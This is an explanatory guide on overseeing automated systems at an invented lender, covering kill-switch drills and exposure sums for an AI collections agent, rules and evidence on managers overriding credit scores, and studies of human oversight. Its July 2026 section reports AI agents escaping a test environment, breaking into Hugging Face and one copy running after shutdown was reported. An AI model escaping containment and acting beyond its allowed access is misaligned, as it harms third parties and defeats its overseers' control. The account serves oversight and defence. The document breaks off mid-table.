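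By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Stopping the orders didn't undo the trades, just as stopping a collections agent doesn't return the payments it has already taken. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement of this rule on brokers' access to the market (SEC, 2013).

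The SEC concluded that Knight had needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, so Knight lacked more than a better stop. For the invented lender, the practical rule is to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards. The case also shows why rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version, needs care. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a way to return an agent to known good behaviour, but Knight's technicians went back to code that nobody had tested for years.

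### The exposure sum

A company can estimate how much an agent will do between the start of a fault and the moment a stop takes hold:

exposure = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)

The invented lender's agent takes 40 actions a minute. About five are messages to customers, and the rest are steps such as looking up balances and updating files. Suppose staff need 12 minutes to detect a fault and 20 minutes to agree to stop the agent, and the stop takes another 3 minutes to work. In those 35 minutes the agent would take 1,400 actions, including about 175 messages. If the officer on duty could decide alone in 2 minutes, the total would fall to 17 minutes, or 680 actions and about 85 messages. The ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would let staff catch about 50 of those messages, so about 35 would reach customers.

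After that change, detection takes 12 of the 17 minutes and becomes the best place to cut further. Halving it would prevent 240 actions, while an instant stop would prevent only 120. Limiting the agent to 20 actions a minute would prevent 340, and the limit would apply even before anyone noticed the fault.

The 3 minutes also depend on engineering. If the agent's credentials last an hour and nobody can revoke them early, a copy that staff have missed could keep working for up to 60 minutes after the order to stop. If all four copies ran for the full 60 minutes, the exposure would be 40 × 74, or 2,960 actions, more than the slow decision produced.

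All of this assumes that somebody detects the fault within minutes, as when a filter picks up a threat of legal action. The complaints trigger would take about ten days on average to catch a small fault. The agent would take 240,000 actions in that time, and cutting the decision to stop it from 20 minutes to 2 would prevent only 720 of them. A fast stop helps least with faults that are hard to notice, which staff have to find by reading samples of the agent's letters and looking for patterns in what customers dispute.

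### Who noticed what in July 2026

Detection took days when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) lists the dates that were public at the end of July. Nobody outside OpenAI then knew exactly when the company had found out, but OpenAI later gave that date in a technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds when the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems and when they lost access.

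| July 2026 | What happened | Days since the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI's agents begin the attack | 0 |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's live systems | 2 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 4 |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing whose | 7 |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected | 8 |
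| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 10 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | 11 |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 12 |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff have by now reported all work by this family of models shut down | 14 |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it found later | 20 |

Hugging Face, the victim, had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI connected them with the intrusion. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face about the attack without suspecting its own agents. The version that turned up on 29 July shows why a company has to check its registry against what is running, even after everyone has reported that the agents are off.

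Dubach puts the total at 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. That is far slower than the invented lender's collections agent, so the exposure came from the length of the intrusion rather than its speed. Hugging Face found that the intruders had spread through its internal systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

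After this and other incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact was not enough and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans. The NCSC also advises companies to make it easy for outsiders to see who is behind an agent's activity. The lender could simply print a phone number on every letter the agent sends and have someone answer it on Saturdays.

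### Agents and models from suppliers

When the vendor that hosts the agent has closed its support desk for the weekend, the hypothetical lender can still revoke the credentials that give the agent access to the lender's customer files, mail system and payment processor account. This won't stop messages that the vendor sends from its own systems using customer data it has already copied, so the lender should insist that all messages go out through the lender's mail system.

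The contract has to cover the rest. It should let named people at the lender order a stop at any hour without giving reasons, and require the vendor to stop every copy, helper agent and queued message within a few minutes. It should also require the vendor to keep the logs, hand them over and take part in drills. A small lender may not get all these terms from a large vendor, so its own controls matter more.

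Duffus and May's demand for warning of model changes also matters here, because a new version may respond differently to the same instructions. The lender needs time to rerun its test cases and, if they go badly, the right to stay on the old version for a while. The vendor may rent the model from another company, in which case the warning has to pass through two contracts. In its May guidance, the NCSC told companies to understand their dependence on other firms' models and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

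A supplier's model can also become unavailable just when a company needs it. When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, it sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini). The suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. It now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

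A second model helps a lender if the first supplier withdraws its service, but it helps less if the lender stopped the agent because of a fault. The second model may work from the same instructions and wrong balances. Three people with a script and access to the payment records are slower, but less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

Security companies are keen to supply the stop. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security software, as saying that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". He claims that his company has been building agents with the necessary controls "for a while now". TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login-management software, says everyone wants a "big red button" and hopes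 that the UK's planned cyber-security law will consider kill switches. Neither man offers test results, so a buyer should ask which of the steps above the product performs, and then test it.

### A stop drill

Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation checks that an agent ordered to stop can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends testing agents while they work together, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. It also argues that an agent should have no access to systems until it has passed.

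The invented lender could run its drill every quarter on a test version of the agent, with made-up customers and the same connections as the real one. On a Saturday morning, without warning the deputy on duty, an engineer makes the agent threaten legal action. The engineer also starts a helper agent that isn't in the registry and sets up three payment instructions: one still in the lender's queue, one with the processor and one complete.

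An observer notes when the fault began, when the deputy learned of it, when she ordered the stop and when the last action took place. The time of the last action should come from the mail system, the payment system and the customer files, since the agent's own report may be wrong. The observer also records which copies of the agent were running before and after the stop, whether each revoked credential still worked when tried again, and what happened to the three payments.

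The lender has to set the pass mark before the test. For example, it might allow no more than 680 actions in total and none more than three minutes after the stop order. Staff would also have to find the hidden helper and account for all three payments, and the fallback team would have to take its first urgent case within 15 minutes.

In the first drill, the fault begins at 10:00. The deputy sees the alert at 10:12 and orders the stop at 10:14, and by 10:17 three of the four copies have stopped. The fourth keeps writing notes in customer files until 10:41, because the file system hasn't rechecked its permission. At ten actions a minute, it adds 240 actions to the expected 680, so the total is 920 and the drill fails. The engineers learn which system to repair without any real customer receiving a threatening letter.

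A drill can cause damage too. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery plan, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The SEC found that the mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The lender should have a second person confirm that the made-up customers and payments are gone before the real agent starts work again.

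A test version may also differ from the live one in ways nobody has noticed, so the lender should stop the live agent too, once or twice a year, at a quiet hour and with the fallback team ready. At $200 an hour, a two-hour live drill costs $400.

Four passes in a year would still be weak evidence that the stop is reliable. A stop that failed half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing four independent drills. The lender can get more evidence by testing the parts more often, for example by revoking a test credential every night and checking that every system refuses it. It should also repeat the full drill whenever the vendor changes the model or the agent gains access to a new system, because the earlier drills tested a different set-up.

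## Writing the rules for overriding a customer score

When the scoring model misjudges a single applicant, the hypothetical lender needs to override that score rather than stop the system, and it needs rules on when a manager may override a score.

### From score to decision

A traditional credit score is a sum of points. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its examiners' manual on credit card lending, explains how developers build one. They study past accounts that went well or badly, pick the facts that best separate the two, and assign points to each possible answer. An applicant might earn points for a clean payment record, low debts and a long time with one employer.

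The lender compares an applicant's total score with its cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 640. An applicant with 652 gets a loan and one with 631 doesn't, unless a manager overrides the result. Some banks now use machine learning to produce the score, according to *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The cut-off works the same way for those scores.

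A score of 631 only ranks the applicant against other people. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender has to look up what share of past borrowers with that score defaulted, preferably among its own borrowers. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20, but the bank itself has five in 20.

The FDIC manual's chapters on scoring and loan approval date from March 2007, but examiners were apparently still using them last year. The FDIC's *Credit Card Lending*, in a copy from July 2025, tells examiners to use the manual as their main reference for credit card banks. The invented lender makes personal loans, but overrides work the same way.

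### Overrides and policy exceptions

A manager can depart from the score, from the lender's written lending policy, or from both.

| | Result without the manager | What the manager does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-side override | Decline, because the score is 631 | Approves | The applicant proves a second income |
| High-side override | Approve, because the score is 652 | Declines | The applicant lost her job after applying |
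| Policy exception | Decline, whatever the score, because a lending rule forbids the loan | Approves | The score is 700, but the applicant has been in her job for two months and the policy requires six |

FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) defines policy exceptions as conditions in approved loans that break the bank's lending policy or guidelines, while the OCC counts every override as a policy exception. A lender that counts overrides and policy exceptions together can't tell whether its managers distrust the score or the policy, so it should record them separately, even when one loan involves both.

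The FDIC also sorts overrides by their cause. An informational override rests on a fact that the score leaves out. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for a certain type of application, and an intuitional override rests on the manager's judgement alone. If the invented lender wants to approve every existing customer who scores at least 630, it can program that rule and save the managers' time. Managers are most useful for informational overrides. Intuitional overrides are the hardest to defend because nobody else can check them.

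### When an override pays

A good loan earns the invented lender $600 and a bad one loses it $4,000, so it takes nearly seven good loans to pay for one bad one. If *p* is the probability that an applicant defaults, the expected profit on the loan is

(1 − *p*) × $600 − *p* × $4,000

which is zero when *p* = 600 / 4,600, or about 13%. A low-side override therefore pays only if the manager's extra information brings the applicant's risk below 13%. A high-side override pays only if it pushes the risk above 13%.

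The further an applicant's score is below the cut-off, the stronger the information she needs to justify an override. Suppose the lender sets its cut-off at the break-even point, a score of 640, where about 13% of applicants default. About 16% default at 631 and about 30% at 590. That means about 15 applicants default for every 100 who repay at 640, compared with 19 at 631 and 43 at 590. A new fact therefore justifies overriding a score of 631 if it is about 1.3 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. At 590, it would have to be nearly three times as common.

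Proof of a second income might well meet the first test, but few facts that a manager can check in twenty minutes would meet the second. This is a good reason to set a minimum score below which nobody may approve a loan. In a made-up table that the OCC uses to show how banks track overrides, 8% of loans with scores between 625 and 649 go bad, as do both of the loans approved below 600.

Across all 1,500 low-side overrides, a default rate of 10% would earn the lender $210,000, while a rate of 16% would lose it $204,000. These figures exclude the cost of the managers' time. If a twenty-minute look at a file costs $15 and a manager reads five files for each one she approves, each override costs $75 in review time, and the default rate across all the overrides has to be below about 11% for the lender to break even. That cost shouldn't change her decision on a file she has already read, because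 the time is spent whether or not she approves it.

The sum leaves out the decision's effect on the applicant. A default damages the borrower's credit record as well as the lender's accounts, and wrongly declining a reliable borrower may send them to a more expensive lender.

### Facts that justify an override

When wrong data make a score wrong, the manager should correct the data and run the score again. If the manager removes the loan that the applicant repaid two years ago from her debts and her score rises to 655, she gets the new loan without an override. The correction also stays in her file for next time. The OCC describes reports in which banks separate scoring errors that could change a decision from minor ones, and a lender needs counts of these errors to find out where its bad data come from.

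Overrides are for facts missing from the data. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of five contributors' views on mortgage lending, includes several examples. Stanley Longhofer, a professor of real estate and finance, describes an applicant who fell behind on payments during a documented illness and has since recovered. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition campaigning for access to credit, wants lenders to consider rent and utility payments when someone has little or no credit history.

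A fact already included in the score doesn't justify an override. If the score includes points for long service with one employer, a manager who approves someone because she has been in the same job for ten years counts those years twice. A manager also shouldn't approve an applicant because the branch is short of its sales target or because the applicant seemed honest on the phone.

Some facts are illegal grounds for an override. The OCC lists the grounds prohibited under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. A manager can also use one of these without naming it, for example by marking down applicants from a particular neighbourhood.

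Reason codes make managers say which fact they relied on. The invented lender could start with a short list.

| Code | Reason | Evidence in the file |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Income missing from the application | Pay slips or bank statements |
| L2 | Good rent or utility record, with little credit history | Twelve months of payments |
| L3 | Past arrears had a single cause that has ended | Proof of the cause and of payments since |
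| H1 | Job loss or large new debt since the application | Employer's reply or new credit report |
| H2 | Documents contradict the application | Copies of both |
| X | Anything else | Written explanation and a second manager's agreement |

The list excludes "good customer" and "manager's discretion" because neither names a fact. If managers use code X for more than about one override in ten, the list probably needs another code.

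The codes also help the people who maintain the model. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, writes in the San Francisco Fed collection that lenders override most often when a score leaves out an important risk factor, so a high override rate may mean that the score needs rebuilding. If 500 of the invented lender's 1,500 low-side overrides carry code L2, the lender should ask its developers whether they can add rent payments to the score. The FDIC notes that managers often keep exception codes on a loan after the original condition no longer applies. If they deleted the codes, they could not later compare those loans with the rest.

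### Who may approve, and which cases they see

Stein argues that override authority should rest with a small number of senior staff, since applicants are more likely to get different treatment when more people can change a decision. The invented lender averages about 12 overrides a working day, so it doesn't need a large team. It lends at most $25,000 and could divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who must agree |
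|---|---|
| Approve a score of 620 to 639, up to $10,000 | One trained manager |
| Approve a score of 620 to 639, above $10,000 | The manager and a credit officer from outside her team |
| Approve a score of 600 to 619, up to $10,000 | The manager and the credit officer |
| Approve a score of 600 to 619, above $10,000 | Nobody |
| Approve a score below 600 | Nobody, though staff can correct the data and rescore |
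| Decline a score of 640 or more | The manager and the credit officer |

The loan amount matters because a mistake on a larger loan costs more. If profits and losses grow in proportion to the loan, a default on a $25,000 loan costs the lender $10,000, and it takes the profit from almost 17 average good loans to recover that.

Declining a loan by mistake can't lose money in the way that a default does, but the lender can't discover the mistake from later repayments. Requiring two people for every high-side override is therefore its only chance to catch the error. At five minutes each, a second look at 1,400 declines takes about 117 hours a year.

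The lender also has to decide which files a manager reviews. If managers review a file only when someone complains or a branch asks on behalf of a customer it favours, confident and well-connected applicants will get most of the overrides. The lender can avoid this by setting a band of scores on either side of the cut-off and sending every case in it to a manager. According to the OCC, most large retail lenders already approve high scores and reject low ones automatically, and send borderline scores to staff. Lenders that use two scores can also refer applicants who pass one and fail the other, which the FDIC calls a gray area.

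Suppose the invented lender's review band covers scores from 620 to 659 and includes 10,000 applications a year. At twenty minutes each, reviewing them takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time managers. A manager reviews an application outside the band only if new evidence turns up.

Longhofer argues that in mortgage lending a decision on a borderline case isn't an override, because the model gave no decision that could be reversed. He has a point about how mortgage lenders work, but a lender that adopts his definition can widen the band of scores it treats as borderline, give its managers far more discretion and report fewer overrides than before. The invented lender should keep 640 as the cut-off inside the band and count every departure from it as an override.

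### Counting and limiting overrides

Override rates also depend on the denominator. The FDIC divides low-side overrides by all applicants who score below the cut-off, and high-side overrides by all applicants who score above it. Other denominators give quite different rates for the same managers.

| Measure at the invented lender | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-side overrides among applicants below the cut-off | 1,500 / 30,000 | 5.0% |
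| Low-side overrides among all approvals | 1,500 / 70,100 | 2.1% |
| High-side overrides among applicants at or above the cut-off | 1,400 / 70,000 | 2.0% |
| High-side overrides among all declines | 1,400 / 29,900 | 4.7% |
| All overrides among all applicants | 2,900 / 100,000 | 2.9% |

Managers seem readier to approve against the score than to decline against it when override rates are calculated with the FDIC's denominators, but the reverse appears true with the other two. Two lenders that both report "5% overrides" may therefore have very different override practices, so a board should ask for the calculation along with the rate.

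US lenders have long repeated that overrides must stay below 10%. A reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether this was true and where it was written. The editors replied that it was the "word on the street" about OCC examiners and did not appear in the written examination procedures. They suggested that lenders set the trigger for auditing overrides at 5% or less. Neither the reader nor the editors specified the denominator, so the invented lender could be exactly at the 5% trigger or well below it.

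The main text of the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the guidance in force at the time, gave no percentage either. It listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses OCC examiners had found but didn't define "excessive". The OCC rescinded that guidance on 17 April 2026, when the three banking agencies replaced their guidance on models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the replacement also drops the earlier guidance's detailed discussion of override analysis. The OCC's credit card handbook isn't on Orrick's list of withdrawn documents, but it relies on two that are. US lenders now have to set and justify their own limits on overrides.

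The limit should trigger an investigation, not serve as a quota. If the invented lender capped low-side overrides at 1,500 and used them up by November, it would have to refuse a December applicant the loan it gave in March to someone with the same score and pay slips. The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off, but accepts that the rate may rise temporarily for good reasons, such as a move to a new scoring system. The FDIC also treats very few exceptions as a warning, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to break. At the invented lender, a rate close to zero could also mean that managers have stopped reading the files.

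The lender should look at each manager's rate as well as the total. If ten managers each handle a random tenth of the applications, each has about 3,000 applicants below the cut-off and would approve about 150 of them at the average rate. If the managers differed only by chance, each would usually approve between about 126 and 174. A manager who approves 210 may have better judgement than her colleagues or may be doing favours, and somebody should read a sample of her files to find out.

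### Discretion and discrimination

A low overall override rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the invented lender's applicants below the cut-off include 20,000 people from one ethnic group and 10,000 from another. If managers approve 1,200 from the first group and 300 from the second, the overall override rate is still 5%, but it is 6% for the first group and 3% for the second.

The US Justice Department's *Complaint* against Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi alleged that the bank scored applicants for home improvement loans between 1995 and 1998 but let individual loan officers override the scores as they saw fit. It also alleged that the bank did little to monitor these officers, who applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly. From 1995 to 1997, according to the complaint, the bank turned down 8.9% of white applicants and 32.0% of African American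 applicants.

Those two figures don't prove discrimination, since the groups may have differed in income or credit history, and about a third of the applications had no score. The OCC produced stronger evidence by comparing applicants with similar qualifications. It concluded that African American applicants for scored loans were at least three times as likely to be rejected. The government alleged that loan officers used high-side overrides against them more often and low-side overrides in their favour less often.

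The bank denied this, and no court decided the case. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, filed with the complaint in 1999, the bank paid $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties based that sum on an average of $12,000 for each rejected application, which implies about 250 applicants. The bank that had taken over Deposit Guaranty had already moved decisions from the branches to a central unit. It also had senior staff review every denial, limited the percentage of overrides and allowed only a few senior managers to make policy-level overrides.

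A lender can run a simpler version of the OCC's test on its own overrides. In ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), Lynn Woosley, a consultant and former Federal Reserve examiner, advises testing high-side and low-side overrides separately. She considers a concentration of high-side overrides in a protected group especially risky, because the lender is refusing people its own policy would accept. Home lenders in the US report their applicants' race, but a lender that makes only personal loans may have no record of race and would have to estimate it.

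If the test finds a gap, the lender should check which applicants its staff asked for more documents. Stein cites tests by fair housing groups in California in which bank staff were less likely to give customers of colour key information that could have strengthened their applications. If nobody asks an applicant about a second income, she can't get an override under code L1, and her file will look as though she had no more evidence to give. The invented lender should send everyone in the band the same request for evidence.

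Longhofer argues that abolishing overrides to avoid the risk would hurt many of the people it was meant to protect. He says research has found that minority and lower-income applicants are more likely to have unusual circumstances that a model can't interpret. Without human judgement, a lender would have to either reject all borderline applicants or accept them all and charge everyone more to cover the extra defaults. He expects lower-income applicants to suffer most either way.

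Chris Aldridge, an executive at Fifth Third Bank, reports in the same San Francisco Fed collection that his bank gave every rejected minority mortgage applicant a second review. Its denial rate for African American applicants in its home market was 25% below the average for lenders there. Aldridge is describing his own bank, and it also had lending targets for each neighbourhood, so the reviews may not explain the difference. Stein is more sceptical and says second reviews can seem "more theoretical than real", merely confirming the first decision.

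Longhofer's argument is persuasive for low-side overrides, but it doesn't justify letting managers freely decline applicants who have passed. The invented lender can widen access by reviewing every decline in the band, regardless of race. Reviewing only minority applicants, as Fifth Third did, would itself treat people differently by race and invite a legal challenge.

In 2026 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or the other listed characteristics, and the new guidance on models doesn't change that. The government accused Deposit Guaranty of intentional discrimination, so a similar case wouldn't depend on disparate impact, the more contested theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because its results are unequal. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.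 Lenders should check the current text of Regulation B and state law before they assume that disparate-impact claims are no longer a risk.

### Fraud scores and account closures

Lenders also score customers for fraud, and a manager reviewing these scores has less time and information. Some models rescore a card account after individual transactions, according to the OCC, so the lender may have to block a payment before anyone can read the file. The manager may see only the words "high risk", because the vendor keeps its signals secret so that criminals can't learn to avoid them. She also can't safely ask the customer about the suspicion, because the customer may be the thief.

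The break-even point is different too. Somebody who borrows under a stolen name will probably repay nothing, so the invented lender would lose the whole $10,000 on an average loan. Approving an application that might be fraudulent is profitable only if the chance of fraud is below 600 / 10,600, or about 6%. This calculation leaves out the harm to an honest customer who can't pay her rent because the lender has frozen her account.

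It therefore makes sense to let the system place a temporary hold by itself but require a person to decide on anything lasting. A fraud analyst who can see the underlying signals should review each hold within a working day. She can release it after confirming the customer's identity with a check that a thief couldn't easily pass, such as calling a phone number that has been on file for years. US law already requires something similar when a credit report carries a fraud alert. The FDIC explains that a bank must verify the applicant's identity and may not refuse credit because of the alert.

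An analyst should need a second person's agreement to close an account, since the customer may find it hard to open another. The analyst should record her reason in a restricted file, even when the lender can't share it with the customer, so that an auditor can check it later.

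## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

The invented lender's rules set out who may override a score and on what grounds, but they don't show whether its managers override scores well. Studies of people working with scores have found both good and bad overrides, and the differences between the studies suggest what the lender should look for in its own files.

### Too much trust and too little

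*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two mistakes that come from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A manager at the invented lender might approve an applicant with a score of 652 without reading the employer's letter in her file, which says she has just lost her job. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The manager might decline an applicant with a score of 631 even though his pay slips show a second income.

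The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes start to ignore it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Credit scores can easily provoke this reaction because some borrowers default even when the forecast is sound. About 13 in 100 borrowers with a score of 640 default, and a manager may remember those 13 better than the 87 who repaid.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of earlier research, most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as in cockpits and hospitals, where there is a right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts. Time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely on a tool too much, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them more careful. People are also more willing to use a tool when they have some control over its output. This is a reason to allow overrides,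 since managers who can occasionally correct a score may follow it more readily the rest of the time.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

Some of the best evidence against discretion comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but still let them hire the person they preferred.

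Workers stayed about 15% longer on average once firms relied on the test, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a digest from NBER, the US economics institute that issued the working paper. This mattered to the firms because the typical worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour rating went unhired. Among the 445 managers they compared, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the ratings of all applicants. Data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign that managers were giving up length of service to get faster workers.

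The study's data didn't include job offers, a weakness acknowledged in the paper. A manager whose green applicants all turned her down therefore looks as if she overruled the test. Managers also weren't given more or less discretion at random, so those with many exceptions may have had a harder time attracting good people.

*Rise of the Machines* avoids that problem with a randomised experiment in car lending. It reports that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit on its loans than the human process did, with 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was wider around approval thresholds where the decision-maker's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

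That should worry the invented lender, because its low-side overrides are all risky loans close to a threshold. But its managers have an easier job, because they start from a score and override it in 5% of the cases below the cut-off, whereas the car lender's experiment compared a human process with an algorithm.

### Suppliers who adjusted a credit model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to an override. Their experiment included 428 suppliers that sold to other businesses on credit and used a neural network's recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half got a slider to raise or lower the limit. The platform told them to use it if they knew something about the customer that called for a different limit. The other half saw only the recommendation, although some could still depart from it.

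Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Their total lending didn't change, so they hadn't simply become stricter. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases.

The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Public information was scarcest for these customers, and a supplier who talked to them every month could know things that were missing from the model's data. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customers were listed companies or private companies with social media accounts.

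A consumer lender should be careful with this result. "Default" here meant a bill up to 30 days late, which is much milder than failing to repay a loan. The researchers didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. The invented lender's managers have never met most of their applicants, so they have less private knowledge to add.

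The working paper found that discretion made payment worse among customers whom many suppliers were competing for. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets and mentions no such harm. The finding of harm therefore deserves less weight than the one about obscure companies.

A newer study of small-business loans helps to reconcile the findings from the car lender and the suppliers. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers who made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to turn into a number, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. Hoffman and colleagues' recruiters may have had such a conflict, because their main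 task was to fill vacancies, which they could do by hiring a yellow applicant who could start soon.

The way a company asks people to use its AI may also affect their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. The invented lender could apply this with little extra work by asking managers to name the strongest fact against the score before they confirm it.

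### Screeners who saw the wrong score

None of these studies shows what people do when a score is plainly wrong, because nobody would deliberately give false scores to staff who decide about real families or loans. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault put wrong values, often zeros, into the model that scored calls to the child-welfare hotline, so staff saw some wrong scores. Since August 2016, they had seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The riskiest calls were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

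De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff had investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls showing a score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated calls whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

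The staff were not following the score blindly, but 57% is still a majority of the false alarms. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. At a lender, a score that overstates risk leads to a wrongful decline, which is the mistake that hurts applicants most, and managers may be least likely to catch it. The comparison with lending is loose, because child-protection staff have good reason to investigate when in doubt.

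De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and had done the job before the score existed. They studied past decisions, so they couldn't test either explanation. The invented lender can give its managers the records, but anyone it hired last year has never judged an applicant without a score. It could have each manager assess a few files a month with the score hidden, then compare that assessment with the score.

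### A biased model and its overseers

Companies often hope that a human reviewer will catch a model's discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

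One group decided without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without any AI, they had favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Neither AI removed their preference for Germans.

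Yet participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion. The professionals missed most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy, but the biased AI's small influence was still enough to pass on some of its prejudice and change who was chosen.

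The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy workshop, concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well for an online game with stakes of a few euros, but professionals whose names appear on real decisions might behave differently. In follow-up interviews, though, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The lender has to fix a discriminatory score rather than count on managers to correct for it.

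The AIs in these studies gave people a number, a colour or a grade. An assistant that explains its advice in fluent sentences may be harder to doubt, so a company that uses one needs its own evidence.

### Testing the approvals

The lender can find out whether its managers resemble the suppliers or the recruiters by waiting to see who repays, then comparing the defaults among its 1,500 low-side overrides with the number the score predicted. Suppose the score predicted 270 defaults (18%) and 225 borrowers (15%) defaulted.

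Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If each borrower defaults independently with a probability of 18%, the standard deviation of the total is

√(1,500 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 15

so the shortfall of 45 defaults is about three standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large in well under 1% of years. On this evidence, the managers can pick the better risks from among the low scores.

The loans still lost $135,000 overall. The 1,275 good ones earned $765,000, but the 225 bad ones cost $900,000. The bad loans were 15% of the total, above the lender's break-even rate of about 13%. The managers can tell better applicants from worse ones, but they approve too many of them.

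Reason codes show which kinds of override reflect skill. In the invented figures, 700 of the overrides are based on missing income (L1) or a good rent or utility record (L2). The other 800 are based on past arrears whose cause has ended (L3) or another written explanation (X). The score predicted 18% for both groups.

| Reason for approval | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Profit or loss |
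|---|---|---|---|---|
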